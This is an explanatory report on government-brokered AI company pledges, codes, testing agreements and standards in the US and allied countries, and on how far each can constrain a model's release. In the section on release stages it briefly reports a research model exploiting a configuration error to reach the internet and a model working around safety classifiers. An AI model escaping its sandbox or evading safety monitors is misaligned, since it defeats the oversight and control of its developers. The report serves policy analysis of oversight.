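# Government-brokered AI company commitments and AI risk management standards in the United States and allied countries

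## What are voluntary commitments and standards, and how could they affect the release of a model?

Voluntary AI commitments are companies' public promises about the safety of their AI systems. Companies usually make them at a government's request, and breaking one carries no legal penalty in itself. AI risk management standards are documents from standards bodies that describe how an organisation should find, measure and reduce the risks of its AI. The United States and its allies have relied on both since 2023. That January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and in July seven companies made eight promises to the White House. More pledges, codes and testing arrangements followed through the end of 2026.

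Most of these texts target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The texts' effect on safety depends heavily on the release decision, in which a company chooses whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a finished model available.

### From training to release

During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until it predicts text well. Further training turns the model into a usable assistant. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. Developers save copies of the weights, known as snapshots, at intervals and test several before choosing one to release.

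Developers report the tests in a system card (or model card), a document published with the model that describes its abilities and limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, covers one release decision in detail. For the tests on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic partly used a "helpful-only" snapshot, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful requests, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered. On two long automated virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the threshold for notable ability.

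Other tests were red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully to find its faults before others do. Anthropic's experts worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, so the results were open to interpretation. Red-teaming can also be much broader. OpenAI described, in a company filing that appears in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, giving more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before launch.

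The developer then compares the results with its risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which its own policy requires new safeguards or forbids release. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached this threshold, and treated it as though it had. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can substitute for the few experts whose skill is now needed to make new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

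A company whose model crosses a threshold can usually still release it after adding safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, these included classifiers (programs that check exchanges as they happen and block dangerous ones), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. On the same day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards.

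In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Everyone involved in this process works for the company or sits on its board. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI has since reworked its controls.

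A model's first users are normally the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Danger can arise well before external deployment, and a promise about public release alone would not cover incidents like the following two. EconoTimes also reported that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. At Anthropic, monitoring of internal use detected rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers.

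After staff come outsiders, and here the choice is much wider than yes or no. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access:

- fully closed, with no outside access;
- gradual or staged access, which widens over time;
- hosted access, where people use the model on the developer's own site;
- access through the cloud or an API, an interface by which customers' software sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers;
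- downloadable access, where others can take a copy of the weights;
- fully open.

Anthropic released the same model weights at two levels of access, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable went to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which had looser safeguards, went to vetted individuals and organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version.

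The order of release steps matters because a developer can reverse the early ones. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of users and a hosted model, which the developer can update or withdraw if a fault appears, and releasing weights only once the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed much the same sequence, with research papers first and weights last. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer cannot retrieve them, and safeguards that run on the developer's computers do not apply to the copies. A commitment or standard meant to influence release can therefore have the most effect before the weights are released.

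In discussing the literature on staged and structured access, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that all of these are decisions a developer makes about its own interface. Commitments and standards can give other people a say in those decisions.

### Five kinds of instrument

Names such as "accord," "framework," "code" and "commitment" are a poor guide to how strongly a document binds a company. It is more useful to ask who wrote the document, who can check whether the company follows it, and what happens if the company does not.

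| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A government and the companies, usually together | Anyone, but only from what the company publishes | Criticism and loss of trust |
| Code of conduct | Governments or an international body, often after consulting companies | Mostly the company itself, through its own reports | Criticism, perhaps removal from a list of signatories |
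| Testing agreement | One company and one government body | The government's testers, within the agreed access | Whatever the two parties agreed, often in private |
| Technical standard | Committees of experts at a standards body | Auditors, if the company invites them or a customer insists | Loss of a certificate or a contract |
| Law | A legislature | Regulators and courts | Fines, court orders or other legal penalties |

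A *pledge* is the quickest to obtain and the easiest to break. The July 2023 promises included testing before release and public reporting of what models can and cannot do. The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) also lists protection for unreleased weights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, objected in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement included no way to hold the companies to account.

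A *code of conduct* is longer and more specific, and companies typically report on their own compliance, as OpenAI did in its account of its GPT-4o testing. Some codes are more closely tied to law. Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act.

A *testing agreement* gives a government access to the model itself, which neither of these offers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported. By May 2026 the government's testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST described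 the result as "voluntary product improvements", meaning that the company still decides what to do about the testers' findings.

A *technical standard* can cover a product or a process. A product standard for a ladder, for example, can state the load it must bear. AI standards more often describe how an organisation should manage itself (who is responsible for risk, what records it keeps, how often it reviews them), so a company could follow one perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, the standard is called "harmonised", and companies that follow it are presumed to obey the law.

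*Law*, unlike the other four, applies to a company without its agreement. The two laws that bear most directly on frontier models are California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with both laws, and kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate policy of its own. A court or regulator can sometimes also hold a company to a promise it made voluntarily.

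Frontier safety frameworks, such as the Preparedness Framework, are published policies in which a developer names dangerous levels of capability and says what it will do when a model reaches them. They belong to none of the five rows. Companies write their own, though governments have asked for them in pledges and legislators have begun to require them. Thresholds for release are mostly found in these frameworks, while the government-brokered texts tend to be more general.

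### The bodies involved

- The White House, the office of the US president, obtained the 2023 pledges under President Biden and another under President Trump in September 2026, an event that Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, described as an agreement by technology leaders to police themselves.
- NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes standards and guidance and cannot enforce them.
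- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that negotiates testing agreements and evaluates models, chiefly for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's counterpart to CAISI and has tested models jointly with it before release.
- The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, collects companies' reports on how they apply it.
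- ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations, publish joint standards on AI that companies anywhere may adopt.
- CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies for AI, write the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act.

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and, as the innovation policy group SSTI noted, adjusted its priorities. By late November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page used a third name, in keeping with President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". News items on the page still used the older acronym. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses the campaign.

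### When a text constrains a release

A company may sign a text, follow it and release exactly the model it would have released anyway. To tell that case from a real constraint takes a test with four parts. A text constrains release only if it

(a) applies to the model,

(b) names a condition for not releasing,

(c) lets someone other than the developer judge that condition, and

(d) attaches a cost to ignoring it.

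For part (a), drafters have to define which models they mean. Many legal duties begin at a certain amount of computing power used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses such thresholds because the laws do, but its *Preparedness Framework* does not, so one framework could cover a model that the other does not. Coverage can also depend on the stage of a model's use. For example, a text may cover sale to the public but not use by staff.

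A company can promise to test a model without promising to withhold it if the test goes badly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the common features of company policies. OpenAI also set a condition for release in its Preparedness Framework, where it undertook not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The effect of that commitment depends on who decides what is sufficient.

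That is the reason for (c), as a dispute over one of Anthropic's thresholds illustrates. The threshold concerns AI that greatly speeds up research, including research on AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, partly because the company saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. By the time of Mythos 5.2, METR was estimating the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz complains more generally that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call, but considers most of these calls good.

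Outside access only partly meets (c). Anthropic's external testers contribute to its launch decisions, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Outsiders with this access can find a problem and perhaps publish it, but the developer still decides whether to release the model unless the text gives their findings some effect on that decision.

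Part (d) matters because delaying a release can put a developer at a disadvantage, especially when a rival does not wait. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. A fine, a lost government contract or a lawsuit might deter a developer from breaking a promise. Public embarrassment might too, if it were bad enough to outweigh the gain from an early launch, but that is hard to establish in advance.

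The test is deliberately strict, and it will miss some real effects. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in 2026, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A policy that a company wrote and judged for itself can evidently affect a release, and a government tester with no power to block a model may still persuade a developer to fix it. But a company that restrains itself can change its mind when competition makes restraint hardest, and protection against that is the main thing a government could hope to gain by asking for a commitment.

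## What did AI companies promise the White House in 2023 and 2024?

The 2023 commitments followed several months of meetings at the White House. In May, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for the technology. The White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June. Officials also consulted 20 other governments, including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

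Seven companies made the promises on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Elon Musk's company xAI never joined, but it signed the White House accord of September 2026.

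The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight promises, grouped under safety, security and trust. Their strength varies widely and often depends on a verb or an adjective.

### Safety

The promise closest to a release decision is the one on testing. Companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming" for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security. They agreed to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

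- biological, chemical and radiological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- a model's use of tools, including control of physical systems;
- a model's ability to copy itself;
- bias and discrimination.

The companies promised to develop a testing "regime" for major public releases, "drawing on independent domain experts". They did not specify how many experts they would use, how long the experts would have or which version of the model they would see. The White House's fact sheet described this as testing before release, but the promise itself does not contain the word "before". Outsiders can check whether a company reports such tests and names its external testers, but it is much harder to tell how thorough the testers were.

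Companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards and, more concretely, to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not founding members. Outsiders can check whether a company has joined a forum, but they usually cannot see what members tell one another, so a company could join, share very little and still claim to have kept its word.

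### Security

The companies promised to "invest in" protecting the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff. They would limit access to employees who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The insider programme must match the protection each company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with poor security could comply with little effort. Outsiders can verify almost none of this unless a company publishes an audit or a theft of the weights reveals a security failure.

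This promise covers theft and unauthorised release, so a company that deliberately publishes its weights does not break it. Ee and O'Brien considered this one of the most notable gaps in the text, because the signers disagreed about open release. Meta had let people download some of its most advanced models, while most other signers were more reluctant to do so.

The companies' other security promise was to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, either through "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" or by adding AI to an existing bug bounty programme. This promise is easier to check because a bounty programme has to be public to work, so outsiders can find it and read its rules. However, the companies set no minimum reward and did not promise to fix the weaknesses people reported.

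### Trust

For AI-generated sound and images, companies promised "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". Provenance data records where a piece of content came from, while a watermark is a signal hidden in the content. Companies also promised tools for checking whether their own systems had made a given item. Researchers can test this by generating an image and looking for the mark. But the promise covers only systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", and it sets no deadline for developing one. It also leaves out text, so Ee and O'Brien warned that written disinformation could remain a problem, though they acknowledged that text is technically difficult to watermark.

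The companies also agreed to publish reports on all "new significant" public releases within scope. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial tests. Anyone can see whether a report exists and which of these subjects it covers. Companies may leave out dangerous-capability results that would not be "responsible to publicly disclose". This is sensible for instructions for making a pathogen, but it makes it hard to tell caution from concealment. The promise sets no deadline, so a report that appears weeks after the model would not clearly break it.

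The last two promises are the loosest. Companies said they would "prioritize" research on societal risks, including bias and privacy, and "commit generally" to strengthening their trust and safety teams. Outsiders can count papers, but without a budget or a baseline they can't tell whether the research has priority. Companies also agreed to "support" AI research on problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. This commits them to build things but doesn't limit any model, and almost any large developer could point to a suitable project.

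Wang, Huang and colleagues later turned the eight promises into a rubric and used it to score the 16 signers on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 54%.

### Which models do the promises cover?

A scope clause limits five of the eight promises: those on red-teaming, model weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports. For the companies that signed in July, these five apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and DALL-E 2 for images.

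The promises therefore did not cover any model then on sale. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that they also would not cover future models that were no more capable than GPT-4, and probably would not cover specialised systems.

Whether the promises cover a model released now depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, they cover practically every flagship model of late 2026, since these are well above that level. If it means the time of release, the promises apply only to a model more powerful than everything already available, and a company in second place could release a very powerful model without testing it. The first reading is more natural because the clause lists particular models. But the companies didn't say who would settle the question or how to measure "overall" power. Under either reading, the promises might not cover a model that was worse than GPT-4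 overall but far better at designing toxins.

The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a different clause, which covers models more powerful than the best one the company itself had produced (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023). The change suits firms such as Adobe and Palantir, whose models might never have reached the industry frontier and so might never have been covered by the July wording. If new models are compared with the company's best as of September 2023, the clause now covers nearly every major model these companies release. If they are compared with the company's best at the time of release, it covers each new flagship but not the smaller models sold alongside it.

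The September text is also weaker because its signers need to consider the five red-teaming subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and each company decides what is relevant. The White House did not specify which version Apple signed.

In both versions, the testing and reporting promises apply to public releases, so neither covers a company's internal use of a new model.

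### Could a failed test stop a release?

The red-teaming promise does reasonably well on coverage, the first part of the four-part test, at least for a new flagship model measured against a fixed 2023 threshold.

It fails on the second, a condition for not releasing, because the companies agreed to test but set no result that would require them to delay, restrict or cancel a release. If testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the company could record the finding, withhold the details as too hazardous to publish, and release the model the next day without breaking the terms of its promise.

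Ee and O'Brien noticed this gap within days of the announcement. They accepted that companies would use the results when deciding whether to release, but found no formal process for doing so. Nothing required a company to brief its senior leaders on the results before they decided, or to let outside experts test the final version rather than an earlier one.

The White House's introduction to the document comes closest to setting a release condition. It says companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before any launch. The introduction describes what the government thinks companies owe the public, and is separate from the list of commitments the companies made.

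Under the promise, independent experts take part in the testing, but the company chooses them and they have no say over the release. The promise also sets no penalty for skipping the testing.

### The objections of 2023

Critics raised many of these weaknesses immediately. On the day of the July announcement, the Associated Press reported that some commitments called for outside oversight without naming who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (published in Fortune, 2023). James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, doubted that the companies would follow through, saying history suggested that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

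Others objected that the promises required little new. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed them as a step forward "even if some companies already fulfill them", but argued that laws were still necessary. The wording of the promises supports the point about existing practice, since a company with a bug bounty programme could satisfy the one on outside reporting by extending the programme to AI. A public promise may still have some value when it describes what a company already does, because it makes stopping more embarrassing.

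The commitments also drew praise, most of it modest. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* quoted Paul Barrett of New York University, who called them "an important first step", and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, who called the announcement "small but positive". In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the commitments offered "some measure of accountability" while binding rules moved slowly through the legislative process.

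The administration largely agreed that the promises were not enough. In its July document, it called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September it described them as a "bridge to government action". On this view, vague wording was acceptable in July because firmer rules would follow, so the defence depends on whether they did.

### Executive Order 14110

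The first binding measure was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons or by evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

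Companies had to tell the government about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to reduce the risks.

The executive order went well beyond the July promises. Reporting was now compulsory and could begin before a model existed, and a company could not withhold a result from the government on the grounds that the public should not see it. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) described the order as also requiring red-teaming. But until NIST had written its testing guidance, the order required companies to report the results of any relevant testing "that the company has conducted", which is more a duty to report tests than to run them. Like the promises, the order did not specify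 any test result that would block a release.

Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every second, they would need about 400 million years to reach that number. For computers it is manageable. The order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, and such a cluster would need

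10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days, at full speed. Real training runs more slowly than the theoretical maximum. At 40% of full speed, the same work would take about 29 days.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. The same cluster could pass it in under 17 minutes. The drafters presumably set it lower because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

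A computing threshold is much less ambiguous than the July scope clause because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and a developer with a more efficient method can build a more capable model without crossing it. Covington expected that the testing and reporting provisions would not cover most AI systems.

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term and less than 15 months after the original order was issued, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) later said that Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The rescission also ended the order's instruction to require the reports.

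### Are the promises still in force?

The revocation did not cancel the commitments, which were the companies' own promises. They predated Order 14110 and did not depend on it. OpenAI, for example, had published the full text on its site in *Moving AI governance forward*.

The clearest sign of a retreat came from Anthropic. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the company had deleted the White House commitments from its website. The article cited the watchdog group The Midas Project. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour the commitments. By 28 August 2025, seven months after the order's revocation, Anthropic (2025) was again listing them among its voluntary commitments. Neither the revocation nor the deletion amounts to a formal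 withdrawal. There is less evidence about what the other 15 signers think they are still committed to, and a company that stopped keeping its promises would have had no duty to announce it.

The companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whose regulations count, how closely they must match the commitments, or whether the commitments expire together or one at a time.

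The question of whether the promises had ended could have come up early, with Executive Order 14110, which covered testing and the security of model weights. The Biden administration evidently did not think the order had ended them, because it added Apple to the list of companies nine months later. No comprehensive federal law has followed. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would continue to rely on self-regulation for major AI developers.

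The better reading of the clause is that all eight promises still apply. The clause refers to the commitments as a set, and neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act nor the EU's AI Act requires companies to work on cancer detection or prioritize research on bias. A company releasing a model today could still argue that one of these laws has triggered the clause, since both overlap with the promises, particularly on public reporting. Anthropic (2026) also separates legal from voluntary measures in its own policies, with one framework for complying with the California law and another for voluntary measures that go beyond or differ from legal requirements.

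The sunset clause also gave companies a possible reason to welcome the promises in 2023. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, suggested that the promises might guide later legislation or "perhaps forestall regulation" if Congress felt less urgency once companies were behaving well on their own. Congress has not passed such legislation, but it has had many other reasons not to, and it would be hard to show that the promises contributed. The promises did lead to a binding duty to report, but the next president ended it.

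## What have allied governments obtained from AI companies?

Other governments began obtaining commitments from AI companies soon after the White House did. Canada published a voluntary code in September 2023, and the G7 adopted one in October. Around its summit at Bletchley Park in early November, Britain obtained written safety policies from companies and an understanding about government testing. More commitments followed at later summits, most recently in the Paris Call of November 2026.

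Some of these texts go further than the White House commitments, especially on outside audits and on models that only a company's staff can use. But none specifies a test result that would stop a release.

### Canada's code

Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced the code on 27 September 2023. The government called it a "critical bridge" to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill it had introduced in June 2022, according to Insurance Portal's *Canadian artificial intelligence code of conduct is voluntary says minister*. The OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, likewise describes the measures as ones to apply "in advance of binding regulation". The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so the code, like the White House promises, was not followed by the law it was meant to precede.

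Canada's innovation department, ISED (2023), lists 18 measures under six principles. The measures an organisation should take depend on whether it develops a system or only manages its operation, and whether the system is available to the public. All developers of general-purpose generative systems should assess foreseeable harms, carry out red-teaming and keep a database of incidents after deployment. If the system is public, its developer should also publish its capabilities and limitations, describe its training data and offer a free way to detect its output. A bank that runs another company's model for its own staff should assess the risks and monitor how people use the system, but it can leave the red-teaming to the developer.

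Signatories to the code undertake to work towards having the "mitigations needed to ensure safe operation" in place before deployment. Developers of public systems should also use several lines of defence, "including conducting third-party audits prior to release".

The audit measure is firmer than anything in the White House text because it requires someone outside the company to do an audit before release. In the White House text, companies promised only that their testing would draw on independent experts. However, the code does not specify who is qualified to audit, what they should examine or what happens if they find a serious fault. A developer could release a model even after an audit found serious faults. The wording on mitigations is similarly weak, because the developer decides which ones are "needed".

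The larger problem is that ISED's list of 46 signatories does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft, so the promise of an audit before release does not cover the most capable models on sale in Canada. The signatories include IBM, Intel, Mastercard, BlackBerry, several research institutes, a charity for blind people and the body that regulates Quebec's real estate brokers. Cohere, a Toronto company, is the best-known developer of large language models among them.

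### The Hiroshima code

The G7 leaders adopted their code on 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, a review of AI policy that Japan began during its G7 presidency. G7 digital ministers endorsed the wider framework around the code that December. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe this framework as a promising sign that governments were aligning their approaches.

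The code is "voluntary guidance" for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse it. Unlike the White House and Canada, the G7 did not publish a list of signatories at launch, so it is harder to tell who has even a moral obligation to follow the code. Some companies volunteered their support. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* endorsed the code on the grounds that it would extend the White House commitments beyond the United States.

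The code has eleven actions, whose subjects CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from a policy research group, sets out. They fall roughly into stages of a model's life:

- **Before release:** identify and reduce risks, keep the system secure, and put safeguards on the data that goes into it.
- **At release:** report publicly on the system, and help people recognise AI-generated content.
- **After release:** watch for weaknesses, and share information with others, including about incidents.
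- **Throughout:** adopt policies on governance and risk management, do safety research, work on global challenges, and help to develop technical standards.

These stages overlap. The code's first action, on risk, applies after deployment as well as "throughout the development of advanced AI systems", as Agence Europe quoted the code on its adoption. It also recommends a mix of internal and independent external testing, including red-teaming.

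Much of this repeats the July 2023 promises, including the research on global challenges, but the code adds limits on release. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, notes that the code prohibits harmful uses that undermine democratic values or human rights and tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety.

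Read literally, that would forbid the release of a dangerous model, which no White House promise did. In practice it is unlikely to stop one, because the code does not define a substantial risk or specify who judges it, and a company that has decided to release a model has normally already concluded that the risk is acceptable.

The G7 leaders promised to review and update the code as the technology changed (govinfo, 2023). The most important later addition was a way to find out what companies were doing to follow the code.

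### Reporting to the OECD

The OECD opened its reporting framework, a questionnaire based on the Hiroshima code, in February 2025. It covers subjects such as how an organisation evaluates risk, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers.

Twenty organisations filed in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta and xAI did not file.

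The filings can contain useful detail, such as OpenAI's account of its outside testing of GPT-4o. But the questions are mostly about an organisation's general practices, so a company can explain how it evaluates models without reporting its results for a particular model. It may also release several models between filings. For a release decision, a system card is usually more informative.

In September 2025, the OECD published an analysis of the first 20 filings. Large technology companies tended to write about risks to society, while smaller organisations concentrated on their own sectors. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still mostly confined to a few large firms. The answers are self-reported and the OECD does not audit them, so the findings are better evidence of which practices companies consider respectable than of how well companies carry them out.

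The framework's main advantage over a press release is that every company gets the same questions. A reader can see that one company describes outside testing in detail and another hardly mentions it. But a poor answer has no consequences, and a company that expects to look bad can choose not to file.

### Britain's requests at Bletchley

Before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so in late October.

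The government published its own paper on good practice at the same time, covering nine areas. Several were also on the White House list, including red-teaming, security for model weights and labels for AI-generated content. The most important new one was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer decides in advance what levels of risk would require action and what that action would be, which could include a pause. Frontier safety frameworks are based on this idea, and including it made the British request the first in this series to address when a developer should stop.

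The government only requested the policies, and companies did not have to adopt its suggestions. Each company described its own practices in its own terms and could revise its policy later. Readers could compare the policies with the government's paper, but the policies were not a common promise.

The summit also produced a statement on safety testing, which the British chair issued on 2 November. The participants accepted that governments had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for serious risks to national security, safety and society. They included the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada, and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China attended the summit but was not part of this statement.

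At Bletchley, companies accepted that a government might be one of their testers, a change in principle from the July promises, which let them choose their own. But this was recorded in a chair's statement, which gives the host's view of what a meeting agreed and is weaker than a text that each company signs. The statement left individual companies and bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute to arrange how early testers would get a model and what would happen if they found a problem.

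### Paris and New Delhi

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set their own risk thresholds. Governments and companies also agreed that the following summit, in Paris, would define red lines for AI, which TVC News described as "risk thresholds that would require mitigations at the international level".

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no commitments from AI companies. Governments and other public bodies agreed to its main text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which set no conditions for companies releasing a model. Fifty-eight countries signed it, including China, France and India, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign.

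Their reasons differed. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, TVC News reported. The American objection was nearly the opposite, as Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Others shared Britain's complaint. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the think tank CSIS, recounts that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

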